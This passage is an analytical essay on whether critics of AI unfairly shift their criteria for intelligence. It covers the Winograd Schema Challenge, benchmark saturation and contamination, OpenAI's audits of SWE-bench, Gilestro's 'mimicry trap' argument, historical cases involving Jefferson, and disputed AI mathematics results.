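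Pinker's defence works for the scientific question, because a model could stop making silly mistakes and still learn language quite differently from a child. His argument about training text can also be tested, since a model that learned just as well from only as many words as a child hears would count against it.

It works less well for the engineering question. If GPT-3's blunders were evidence that bigger models wouldn't be enough, then bigger models without those blunders are some evidence that they might be. Pinker also argued that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or to write an article or a legal brief because it wasn't built to handle people's intentions. People now use language models for all three, so that should count at least a little in the other direction. Concrete bets would help here, like the ones Aaronson mentioned that Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander had made about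 what AI would be able to do by 2030. Their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric did.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Davis had also helped develop a test that machines later passed. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with puzzles about pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if you change "large" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque named the challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair of sentences. In one, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other, because "they" advocated it.

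People usually answer without noticing that there was a choice. It seemed that they must be using common sense, in this case the knowledge that a thing won't fit into a container if the thing is too big or the container is too small. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), presented a collection of such puzzles, with rules meant to block the obvious shortcuts:

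- **The meaning of one word can't settle it.** A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were carcinogenic is no good, because women can't be carcinogenic.
- **Nor can word association.** If a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program could guess the answer from how often "racecar" and "fast" appear together.
- **The sentences come in pairs.** A rule that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun, will be right for one sentence and wrong for its twin. It therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing.

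The three researchers called the test "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge amount of English text probably wouldn't help much. According to Isaak and Michael's *Tackling the Winograd Schema Challenge Through Machine Logical Inferences*, Levesque said that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was probably thinking, in the full sense we usually reserve for people.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that others had doubts from the start. Hofstadter emailed Davis in February 2011, when no program could do the puzzles, to warn that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. In 2012 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the challenge's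 designers whether passing it would convince them that a system was intelligent.

In the only contest, held in 2016, six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems of a simpler kind, and the best got 58% right. In 2018, researchers scored 63.7% by replacing "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choosing whichever sentence a language model rated as more probable. Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019 by giving a model extra training on similar puzzles. By November, another team had reached 90.1% with a model trained on tens of thousands of puzzles written by online workers. In most studies, people score between 90% and 96%.

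Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving the puzzles is not a good stand-in for common sense, let alone for intelligence. A sceptic determined to reject any result would have said the same, so their reasoning matters. Like Lakatos's teacher, they named the step that had failed, which was the assumption that a machine would need common sense to work out the pronoun because people use it. They also admit that the puzzles left out a lot of common sense. Only one was about what people believe about other people's beliefs, and hardly any needed the kind of knowledge involved in knitting or farming. Their main reason predates the result, because Hofstadter had sent it to one of them eight years earlier.

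But they still needed evidence that the models were succeeding without common sense. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this by deleting both nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Nobody should be able to do better than chance on these, yet a model that scored 89.7% on the full sentences still got 61% of the fragments right, so the remaining words in some puzzles contained clues to the answer. When the researchers gave credit only for getting both sentences of a pair right, the model's score on the full sentences fell to 79.4%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing.

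The drop from 89.7% to 79.4% is less damaging than it sounds. The two figures fit a set of 136 pairs in which the model got both sentences right in 108 pairs and missed exactly one in each of the other 28. To get both right, it had to change its answer when the key word changed, which no rule that ignores the word can do. It failed to respond to that word in the other 28 pairs, where it gave both twins the same answer. Scoring by pairs would lower human scores too. Someone who gets 92% of the sentences right could score as low as 84% on pairs, so it would be unfair to compare the model's pair score with the usual per-sentence human score.

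Elazar and colleagues have a better argument. They devised a version of the puzzles that models could attempt without extra training, and when they scored it by pairs, the popular models they tried did no better than chance. Common sense shouldn't depend on having practised thousands of pronoun puzzles. The case for discounting the pass was good but incomplete, because they didn't run this test on GPT-3, which scored 88.3% on the original puzzles without special training. That score is also suspect, since GPT-3's training text had included some of the questions.

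The record on new predictions is mixed. The tens of thousands of extra puzzles came from WinoGrande, a larger collection whose designers filtered out many questions that a simple program could answer from word associations. They hoped that machines would need common sense to pass it. Models' scores rose from 79% to 91% in about a year, while people score 94%. Kocijan and colleagues say that this happened "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning", and they give examples of badly written WinoGrande questions. They may be right. But if we take every pass to show only that the test was bad, "common sense" comes to mean whatever machines can't do yet.

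They suggest some alternatives. One is to ask a model to identify the correct explanation for its answer. Several researchers had proposed asking for explanations by 2013, long before any machine passed the original test, and in 2022 models that solved the puzzles often couldn't identify the right explanation. This is a good replacement because the idea came before the result and a model could have passed. The other suggestions, which include answering open questions about a long document and carrying out a new task from verbal instructions, are less definite because they set no score that would count as success. Models now do both routinely, though not always well, so anyone who accepted those suggestions in 2022 should give this some weight.

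The new standard doesn't invalidate the machines' earlier failures. Anyone with common sense and good English can solve these puzzles, so the programs that failed in 2016 lacked at least one of these.

### Mastered tasks and worn-out tests

The problem with the Winograd puzzles was construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A test can also stop being useful because the best systems all get about the same score. Researchers call such a test saturated, and they need a new one to tell the systems apart.

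Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 tests of language models and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. Their measure compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the standard error of that gap (SE), which is roughly how much it might vary by chance:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation = exp(−R²)

When the gap is small compared with the noise, R is close to 0 and saturation is close to 1. Saturation of 0.7 or more counts as high.

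Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90%. By this method the standard error is about 9 points and saturation is 0.95. If the scores were 42% and 40%, saturation would rise to 0.98, even though the models would be getting most questions wrong. So the index can't distinguish a task that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck. Akhtar and colleagues recognise this and say that true saturation also requires scores near the test's ceiling. But they estimate the ceiling from the best score so far, which the best model always reaches.

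The figure of 29 is also rough. The researchers treat each test as if it had the square root of its actual number of questions, to stop a few very large tests from dominating the results. The saturation in the first example would be 0.38 if all 400 questions were counted. When they varied choices like this one, the ranking of the tests stayed much the same, but more than half moved to a different category. They found that older tests and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions private didn't seem to help, though only four of the 60 tests had private questions.

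Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation isn't bad in itself. If a test is valid and models converge near the top of it, they may well have mastered the task. If they converge because the scores are noisy or the questions don't go deep enough, they may have weaknesses that the test can't detect. It makes sense to look for a new test in both cases, but needing one doesn't make the old scores less valid. A height chart that stops at 1.5 metres is useless for comparing tall people, but they are still taller than 1.5 metres. A critic who wants to discount the old scores needs separate evidence, such as leaked answers or a shortcut.

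### Corrections that favour the machine

Flaws in a test can also make machines look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a popular programming test. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue in open-source software. A model reads a description of the issue and writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes hidden checks. Three experts had vetted every problem before OpenAI released the test in 2024. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only six points, to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

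Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Some checks were too narrow. One accepted a fix only if it included a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. Others were too wide, and failed models for not fixing things nobody had asked them to fix.

That comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the test. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, so 80.9% may have been close to the most a model could legitimately score. Anyone who cited the unsolved fifth as proof of what machines couldn't do was relying heavily on faulty marking.

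The audit also found a problem that made the models look better than they were. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, along with models from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes, so the models must have seen this material in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that were supposed to be almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting that the checks required but the description did not, and linked that setting to the right version of the software.

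The audit also provided little evidence about checks that are too lenient, because the engineers looked only at problems that a model had trouble solving. METR found that about half of the AI-written fixes that passed such checks weren't good enough for real projects, which suggests that overly lenient checks are common too. OpenAI has an obvious interest in its models' scores, but it cast doubt on its own model's passes as well as its failures, as it would if it were trying to correct the measurement.

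OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. This time the reviewers also counted a problem as broken if its tests let incomplete fixes through. Since 80.3% and 30% add up to more than 100%, the best model must have passed some of the broken problems. Some of those passes may be undeserved, so nobody can correct the model's score just by adding marks for unfair failures.

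## When rejecting the result is denial

When OpenAI's engineers audited SWE-bench Verified, they could have found that the unsolved problems were fair. Someone in denial isn't open to such a surprise, because they have already decided that machines aren't intelligent and change the criteria for intelligence whenever a result suggests otherwise.

This definition leaves out motives. A translator who is afraid of losing her job may point out that a translation program had already seen the test passages. Her fear gave her a reason to look for the leak, but the leak is real, so the score should count for less. A philosopher with nothing at stake may hold a view that no result could affect. It is also easier to find out what someone would accept as evidence than why they want to believe something.

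The philosopher Antony Flew described a similar move in 1975. A Scotsman reads about a sex offender in Brighton and says that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a worse one in Aberdeen and says that no *true* Scotsman would. Evidence could refute his first claim but not the second, because he now counts only well-behaved people as true Scotsmen. This is Lakatos's monster-barring again, and critics of AI do it when they change "machines can't reason" to "machines can't *really* reason".

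It can be fair to object that a machine isn't "really" reasoning. Someone who eats steak every Friday isn't really a vegetarian, because "vegetarian" already meant someone who doesn't eat meat. It helps to ask whether "reasoning" already excluded what the machine does, and whether the speaker can explain how to tell real reasoning from apparent reasoning.

### The mimicry trap

The neurobiologist Gilestro (2026), in *The Mimicry Trap*, argues at length that scepticism about AI often works like this. His argument goes roughly as follows:

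1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, especially new ones, through flexible behaviour.
2. We credit people and animals with it because of what they do. Nobody looked for a special substance in an octopus before calling it clever.
3. Language models now do many things that we would take as evidence of intelligence in a person.
4. Many critics accept that the models do these things, but call the performance mimicry and say that real understanding is missing.
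5. These critics can't say what a machine would have to do to show real understanding, so no result could prove them wrong.
6. They are therefore applying a double standard, and their claim isn't an empirical one.

He concludes that a machine's performance should count as "not proof but evidence" of intelligence, and he leaves consciousness aside. This modest conclusion seems right, but his argument for it has some problems.

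We often ask how people and animals got the right answer. Teachers tell pupils to show their working, universities watch candidates during exams, and Pfungst investigated how the horse Clever Hans got his sums right. Gilestro says that when people succeed at a task, we don't demand proof that they succeeded for the right reasons. That is mostly true where we already know how people usually acquire the skill.

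He is also inconsistent about whether a machine's workings matter. He treats it as a warning sign when critics object to how a machine does something rather than what it does. But some of his best evidence is about how machines work. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They found that the model's internal activity encoded the positions of the pieces. Gilestro reasonably takes this as evidence against the view that such models only stitch symbols together. But if evidence from inside a machine can strengthen the case that it is intelligent, such evidence can also weaken that case.

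The fifth step describes some critics, but not obviously the ones Gilestro examines most closely. In a 2025 paper, Loru and colleagues compared how well six language models and untrained people judged the credibility of news sites. The models agreed with expert ratings on 85–97% of the unreliable sites, while the people did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues still warned of "epistemia", their word for an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces checking. Gilestro asks what would count as judgement if the models' performance doesn't.

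One possible answer is success on sites whose reputation the models couldn't have learned. Researchers could use sites that started after the models were trained, or swap the names on familiar ones. A model that judges the content should still do fairly well. (Researchers would also need to report accuracy on reliable sites alongside the 85–97%, since a model that called every site unreliable would score 100% on the unreliable ones.) Complaining that the models got the right answers for the wrong reasons becomes denial only if the critic would ignore the results of such a test.

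### What Jefferson wrote about Phillis Wheatley

Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, whom slave traders brought to Boston in 1761, when she was seven or eight. By her early teens she was writing accomplished poetry in English. In 1772, after printers refused to believe the poems were hers, eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her and signed a statement that she had written them.

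According to Gilestro, Thomas Jefferson later dismissed her as an "ape of genius" who could imitate the forms of poetry but lacked real creative intelligence. Gilestro thinks Jefferson could not call the poems technically deficient, so he inferred an invisible defect in the poet from his beliefs about Africans. Gilestro says explicitly that he isn't comparing the moral stakes with those of the argument about AI.

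But the phrase "ape of genius" isn't in Jefferson's passage about Wheatley in *Notes on the State of Virginia*. He wrote there that religion had produced a "Phyllis Whately" but "could not produce a poet", which Richmond (1974) quotes in *The Critics*. He also claimed that Black people had "misery enough, God knows, but no poetry", which the Jamestown-Yorktown Foundation's *Phillis Wheatley* says was wrong. He called the poems "below the dignity of criticism", as Gilestro himself reports.

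Jefferson said that the poems were bad, which other readers could check by comparing them with poems by white Americans. The writer Gilbert Imlay did this in a reply that *Telling Her Glories with a Faithful Tongue* reproduces, asking "what white upon this continent has written more beautiful lines". His question is a good reply to a double standard. It would have been useless against someone who thought that no poem, however good, could show that its author was a poet, though Jefferson's passage doesn't quite say that.

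Gilestro also describes what the examiners asked Wheatley, although Gates (2003), in *Phillis Wheatley on Trial*, says that the details of the meeting "have been lost to history". The example still shows an unequal burden of proof, since white poets didn't normally have to face a committee. It is weaker evidence that critics accepted the quality of her work but dismissed it as mimicry.

### Is the contamination objection unfalsifiable?

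Critics can dismiss a model's success by blaming contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in its training data. Gilestro calls this objection "unfalsifiable by design", because a critic can attribute any success to memory. But he later says contamination "can be empirically investigated", and cites Feng and colleagues (2026) as evidence. They ran a Google system on 700 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and mathematicians confirmed five seemingly new solutions. The researchers then searched the system's written reasoning for signs that it had retrieved the answers.

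He is right about that, so he is wrong to call the objection unfalsifiable. A tester can keep the questions private or use problems written after the model's training ended. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If it had done equally well on both sets, there would have been much less reason to suspect that it had memorised the older ones.

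That did happen with some models on a different test. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new arithmetic problems to match a popular school-level set. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about as well on both. The objection is therefore falsifiable, and it was right about some models and mostly wrong about others.

Gilestro complains that critics now want problems that are provably absent from the training data, a standard he calls "nearly impossible to satisfy". His own example comes close to satisfying it. Google's Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers keep each year's problems secret until the contest.

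A critic could still say that those problems resembled older ones, and could test this by changing the details that matter. But some critics say only that something similar must have been in the training data. If they won't say how similar, or predict which new problems the model will fail, no result can count against their claim. Gilestro's description is accurate for this version of the objection.

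He also says that nobody discounts a human expert's knowledge because it came from books. But we discount the marks of a student who saw the exam the night before. We should discount a model's score for the same reason if it learned the answers to that particular test, but not merely because it learned mathematics from a trillion words of text.

His argument from size doesn't remove this worry. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, takes up about 140 gigabytes, and he estimates that its training text was 30 to 100 times larger, so the model cannot have stored all of it. But it would still have plenty of room for a test, because 1,000 questions of 1,000 characters each take up about one megabyte, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the model's size.

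### Seven warning signs

Gilestro offers seven tests for detecting denial. The table lists them, with an added column for cases in which an honest critic might show the same sign.

| Test | Warning sign | When it may be innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | The critic can't name a result that would change their mind | They are still working out a standard they hold but have never put into words |
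| Consistency | The critic is stricter with machines than with people | There is evidence that the same score means less in a machine |
| Goal-post | The critic endorsed a test and drops it after a pass | The pass revealed a flaw that they can demonstrate |
| Mechanism | The critic objects to how the machine works, not what it does | The mechanism predicts where the machine will fail |
| Environmental exposure | The critic counts learning against a machine but not a person | The machine learned the answers to the test itself |
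| Invisible absence | The critic says that something undetectable is missing | The claim is about consciousness, not ability |
| Ontological precedence | The conclusion follows from what the machine is | The critic always said so and defends it separately |

Gilestro accepts that a legitimate critique may show one or two of these signs, but says that several together indicate a predetermined conclusion. Counting the signs could mislead, because they overlap. Someone who thinks that no computer program can understand anything will probably fail the falsifiability, mechanism, invisible-absence and ontological-precedence tests, so that one opinion would count as four signs.

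The consistency test is probably the most useful. Papert made the complaint behind it in his 1968 memo on Dreyfus, where he accused critics of holding machines to a standard that most people would fail. A program's inability to write a great symphony doesn't show that it lacks intelligence, because hardly anyone can write one. Critics may still ask for a great symphony if someone claims that the machine is a great composer, but they can't treat failure as proof that it isn't intelligent unless they would conclude the same about most people.

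Gilestro makes the same complaint about how people interpret models' mistakes. Earlier language models often said that "strawberry" contained two r's, and people cited this as proof that the models didn't understand language. Models receive text in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so they don't see the letters directly. He compares this to people being unable to work out 347 × 892 instantly, which doesn't mean they don't understand multiplication.

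Papert's charge doesn't apply here, because most people *can* count the letters in a word. The explanation about chunks is a better defence. It predicts that a model will have trouble with spelling but not particularly with meaning, which anyone can check.

Consistency also doesn't require us to draw the same conclusion from the same score. A high mark in a law exam may be weaker evidence of ability in a language model than in a student, for the reasons given earlier. We should require the same ability of both, even if the same test provides different amounts of evidence about each.

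### Precedents from arithmetic and animals

The historian Lorraine Daston has described how arithmetic lost its standing as a mark of intellect. Many Enlightenment philosophers considered calculation central to good reasoning. Then in the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the production of enormous mathematical tables like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, others turned them into simple steps, and a large group of workers did the sums. Charles Babbage later reported that nine-tenths of these workers knew only how to add and subtract, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

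Arithmetic began to lose status long before calculating machines were common, so people had no need to protect human pride from them. They also had good evidence that someone could calculate accurately without understanding much mathematics. This early loss of status therefore looks more like correction than denial.

Tool use is a harder case. In 1960 Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees in what is now Tanzania strip the leaves from twigs and use them to fish for termites. Anthropologists had often defined human beings as the animal that makes tools. Louis Leakey, who had sent her there, said anthropologists would now have to redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human.

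Later evidence made it harder to redefine "tool". *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) cites reports that chimpanzees improve a tool in stages, sometimes before using it, which suggests that they have a form in mind. New Caledonian crows make hooks for catching insects.

It was reasonable to redefine "man" because everyone already knew which creatures were human, so a definition that included chimpanzees was a bad one. But we don't already know whether machines can be intelligent. Someone who rejects a test of intelligence only because a machine passed it is assuming that they can't.

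The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the term "anthropodenial" for ruling out human-like explanations of animal behaviour in advance. He argued that if two related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. This argument doesn't carry over directly to language models, because they aren't related to us. Gilestro replies that octopuses are only very distant relatives, and we still accept them as intelligent because they solve new problems.

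But language models, unlike octopuses, are trained on a vast record of what people say to produce text like ours, so we should expect some resemblance whether or not they have abilities like ours. Solving an unfamiliar problem is better evidence of those abilities than sounding human, and it is evidence of ability in octopuses too.

### What reading about AI does to people's criteria

Psychologists have tested whether news about AI changes people's ideas of what matters. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published five studies in 2023, with 5,111 participants in all. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes the basic design. Two hundred people rated how capable humans and AI were on 20 traits. The researchers chose ten traits that AI shares, such as using logic and language, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as humour, morality and love.

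About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential. Further experiments looked at other explanations, including that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In one, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect.

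Santoro and Monin had also expected people who read about AI to see the traits it shares with humans as less essential to being human, but these readers still considered logic just as essential. So the experiments support only part of the usual story about moving the goalposts. They suggest that people look for something new that machines can't do, but not that people discount what machines can already do.

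The participants were also rating what is essential to being *human*, so someone who decides that love matters more than they thought hasn't necessarily changed their mind about what counts as intelligence.

The size of the shift also matters, but neither Simmons nor Santoro and Monin's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives it. With two groups of about 400, a difference of only 0.14 standard deviations would usually be statistically significant. An effect that small could be real without explaining much of what people say about AI. Santoro and Monin also note in the summary that they ran the study in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they ask whether regular users still feel threatened.

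Later studies aren't direct replications, and their results are mixed. The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that people who rated a human-made sculpture after evaluating an AI-made one gave more weight to criteria that apply less well to AI. It also found a shift towards such criteria in Reddit art forums and Artnet reviews after ChatGPT's release, though other things in the art world may have changed at the same time. *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers* (Magni, Park and Chao, 2023) reports four creativity studies with 2,039 participants, in which people "sometimes—but not always" gave work a lower rating if they thought AI had made it.

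Contact with AI may affect people differently from reading about it. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) questioned people before and after they saw a language model's responses. Afterwards, they considered agency (the ability to do things) and experience (the ability to feel) less uniquely human.

Pan, Xu and Ward's *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents* surveyed 487 teenagers recruited in the United States and found that those who used AI more saw a smaller difference between people and machines. Each extra point on a five-point scale of AI use was associated with a gap about 0.6 points smaller for agency and 0.8 points smaller for experience, on scales from 0 to 10. The survey measured only associations, so it doesn't show that using AI made the gap smaller. Teenagers who already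 thought of AI as human-like may have used it more.

These findings count against the idea that every advance in AI makes people defend human uniqueness more strongly. They are still compatible with Santoro and Monin, because people may think a trait is both less unique to humans and more essential to being human.

None of these studies provides much evidence about experts. A researcher who rejects a benchmark may feel as defensive as anyone else, but has usually given reasons that others can check. To find out whether experts move their criteria, someone would have to ask particular experts what would persuade them, record their answers, and ask them again after a machine has done it.

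### People who never thought behaviour was enough

Some critics have rejected behavioural tests from the beginning. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man in a room who gives perfect replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the characters, but doesn't understand a word of the language. Searle used this to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding, a view he later applied to Deep Blue. Holding a view consistently doesn't make it right, so his argument still has to be judged on its merits.

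Gilestro thinks Searle's Chinese room argument fails because no single part of the brain understands language either, so the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding. Searle answered this kind of objection in his original paper by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does everything in his head. The man would then be the whole system, and Searle argues that he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle's opponents reply that the man might be running a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself. No benchmark is likely to settle that dispute.

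Searle's view is open to some evidence. He thought it was an empirical question whether Martians with brains made of different stuff could have minds, because that depended on whether their brains had the same causal powers as ours. But like any critic who gives no weight to a machine passing a test, he can't count its mistakes in his favour.

Ned Block's view leaves more for researchers to investigate. He used an imaginary lookup-table machine to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Gilestro points out that nobody could build that machine, so any real one that passes a demanding test must be doing something more interesting than looking up answers. People who accept Block's argument should care what that is, so findings like the one about Othello should affect their opinion.

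The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as "agency without intelligence". On Gilestro's account, Floridi defines intelligence as requiring the processing of meanings and says that language models work only on the form of text. It follows that they have no intelligence, however well they perform. Floridi can define the word this way, but he then needs an independent argument that brains process meanings and language models don't. Gilestro notes that Floridi himself says neuroscience has only begun to explore how people process meanings.

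Gilestro also accuses Floridi of moving the goalposts. In 2023 Floridi cited language models' failures at simple mathematics and trivial logic, and Gilestro says Floridi switched to arguing from how the models work once newer ones did better. But Floridi was already saying in 2023 that models could produce text indistinguishable from a person's while lacking any intelligence, so he may not have changed his criterion. The complaint that applied to Davis on chess is fairer. If the failures supported Floridi's view, the later improvements should count a little against it.

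### A crowd with different standards

A group can seem to move the line even when nobody in it has changed their mind. Suppose that of 100 people, 30 take chess as the mark of intelligence, 30 take Go and 40 take conversation. When a machine wins at chess, 70 people say this isn't real intelligence. When another wins at Go, 40 still say so. A journalist could easily find someone to dismiss each result and conclude that sceptics keep changing their criteria, though none of them has.

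Something like this seems to be happening with artificial general intelligence. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes an observation that today's best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI but fall well short of others'. A friend of the Scientific American writer suggested that most people in 1995 would have called current AI humanlike. He may be right, but many of today's sceptics might have disagreed with that majority in 1995 too.

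Gilestro's own history has this problem. He says that critics have "largely abandoned" the Turing test since machines began to pass it, but some philosophers and AI researchers had rejected the test decades earlier. He also describes demands rising from average to expert performance and then to provably new discoveries, without showing that the same people made each demand.

In the made-up example, the number of sceptics falls after each success. If surveys kept finding as many sceptics among the *same* people, some of them would have to be changing their criteria. But they might be doing so because they learned something about the test, as Hofstadter did with chess. To show denial, an accuser must find someone who treated a result as good evidence beforehand and then dismissed it without a reason that would have mattered if the result had gone the other way.

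Jefferson left a record of this kind about Benjamin Banneker, a free Black astronomer who sent him an almanac and a long letter in 1791. Jefferson replied that nobody wished more than he did to see such proofs of equal talent, and told the French mathematician Condorcet that he had seen "very elegant solutions" to geometrical problems by Banneker. But in 1809 he wrote to the poet Joel Barlow that he suspected a neighbour of helping with the almanac, and that Banneker's letter showed "a mind of very common stature". The suspicion might have been worth investigating, but Jefferson offered no evidence that Banneker had needed help.

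## Late acceptance, and how to tell it from denial and correction

Jefferson praised Banneker's work and later took the praise back. Other people do the opposite and accept a result after dismissing it for months or years. Lag is the delay between a sound result becoming available and its acceptance by people who would accept it on the evidence. During the delay, these people are hard to tell from people in denial, because both say that no machine has really done the task.

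Some people accept a result late because they haven't seen it. GPT-4.5's success in a Turing test barely made the news, so many people who still say machines can't pass have probably never heard of it. People can also be late because they judged from an older or weaker system, are waiting for somebody to check the result, or have published the opposite view and find it hard to give up. This last cause most resembles denial, but someone who is only late eventually accepts the result.

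### Conclusions drawn from old models

Academic papers are often a poor guide to what AI can do, because most of them describe models that better ones had already overtaken. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to sift through 112,303 papers, and kept 18,574 that tested named language models on applied work such as medicine, law or coding. They scored the best model in each paper on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. Then they compared it with the best model available when that paper's researchers ran their tests.

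Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later.

The size of the gap is uncertain, because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points, and among the 746 scorable papers that gave a date, it was 3.52. So the typical gap at the time of testing may be much smaller than the headline figure. When they assumed no delay, the median rose to 14.84 points, which is roughly the gap on the day of publication, when people start reading the paper.

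Readers often can't tell that any of this matters, because about half of the abstracts, by the same study's estimate, drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" may be reading about a cheap model with its reasoning mode switched off. If she believes the abstract, her view is out of date, but she isn't refusing to look at evidence.

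The gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions about AI than in papers with positive ones, a difference well within the noise. If researchers were picking weak models to make AI look bad, the negative papers should have had larger gaps. The result suggests that enthusiasts rely on old models about as much as sceptics do, though it doesn't show why any particular researcher chose a model.

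A much smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), covered 40 publications and found that the newest model each one named was typically about nine months old when the work appeared. It rightly notes that an old study can still be right about the system it tested. People go wrong when they quote the study's conclusion in the present tense. Neither audit shows that the old failures would disappear on newer models, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests. If someone cites a failure from 2023, the best response is to try the task on a current model, which may fail too.

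### Mathematicians who were right to wait

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that lists the problems Erdős posed, called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" only means that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the researchers involved admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

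Anyone who had waited a few days would have had nothing to take back. GPT-5's search was still useful, because old proofs can be hard to find when they are scattered across papers that use different terms. The mathematician Terence Tao thought such literature searches were the most immediate use for AI in mathematics.

Feng and colleagues, who ran the Google system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, checked the results before announcing anything. An automatic filter left 212 possible solutions, and experts could clearly grade 200 of them. They found that 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct, but 50 of the 63 answered a reading of the question that Erdős can't have intended. Of the remaining 13, eight were for problems that already had solutions in the literature. That left five answers that were correct, relevant and apparently new, and Feng and colleagues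 thought the problems had stayed open mostly because few people had tried them.

In October 2025 it was fair to say that AI had only found proofs that already existed. By early 2026 it had produced five new ones, so anyone still making that claim had to find something wrong with them or admit that the claim was out of date.

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, was far larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant.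 The independent panel of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed the findings.

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the majority that have no Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him, and just one had a formal check.

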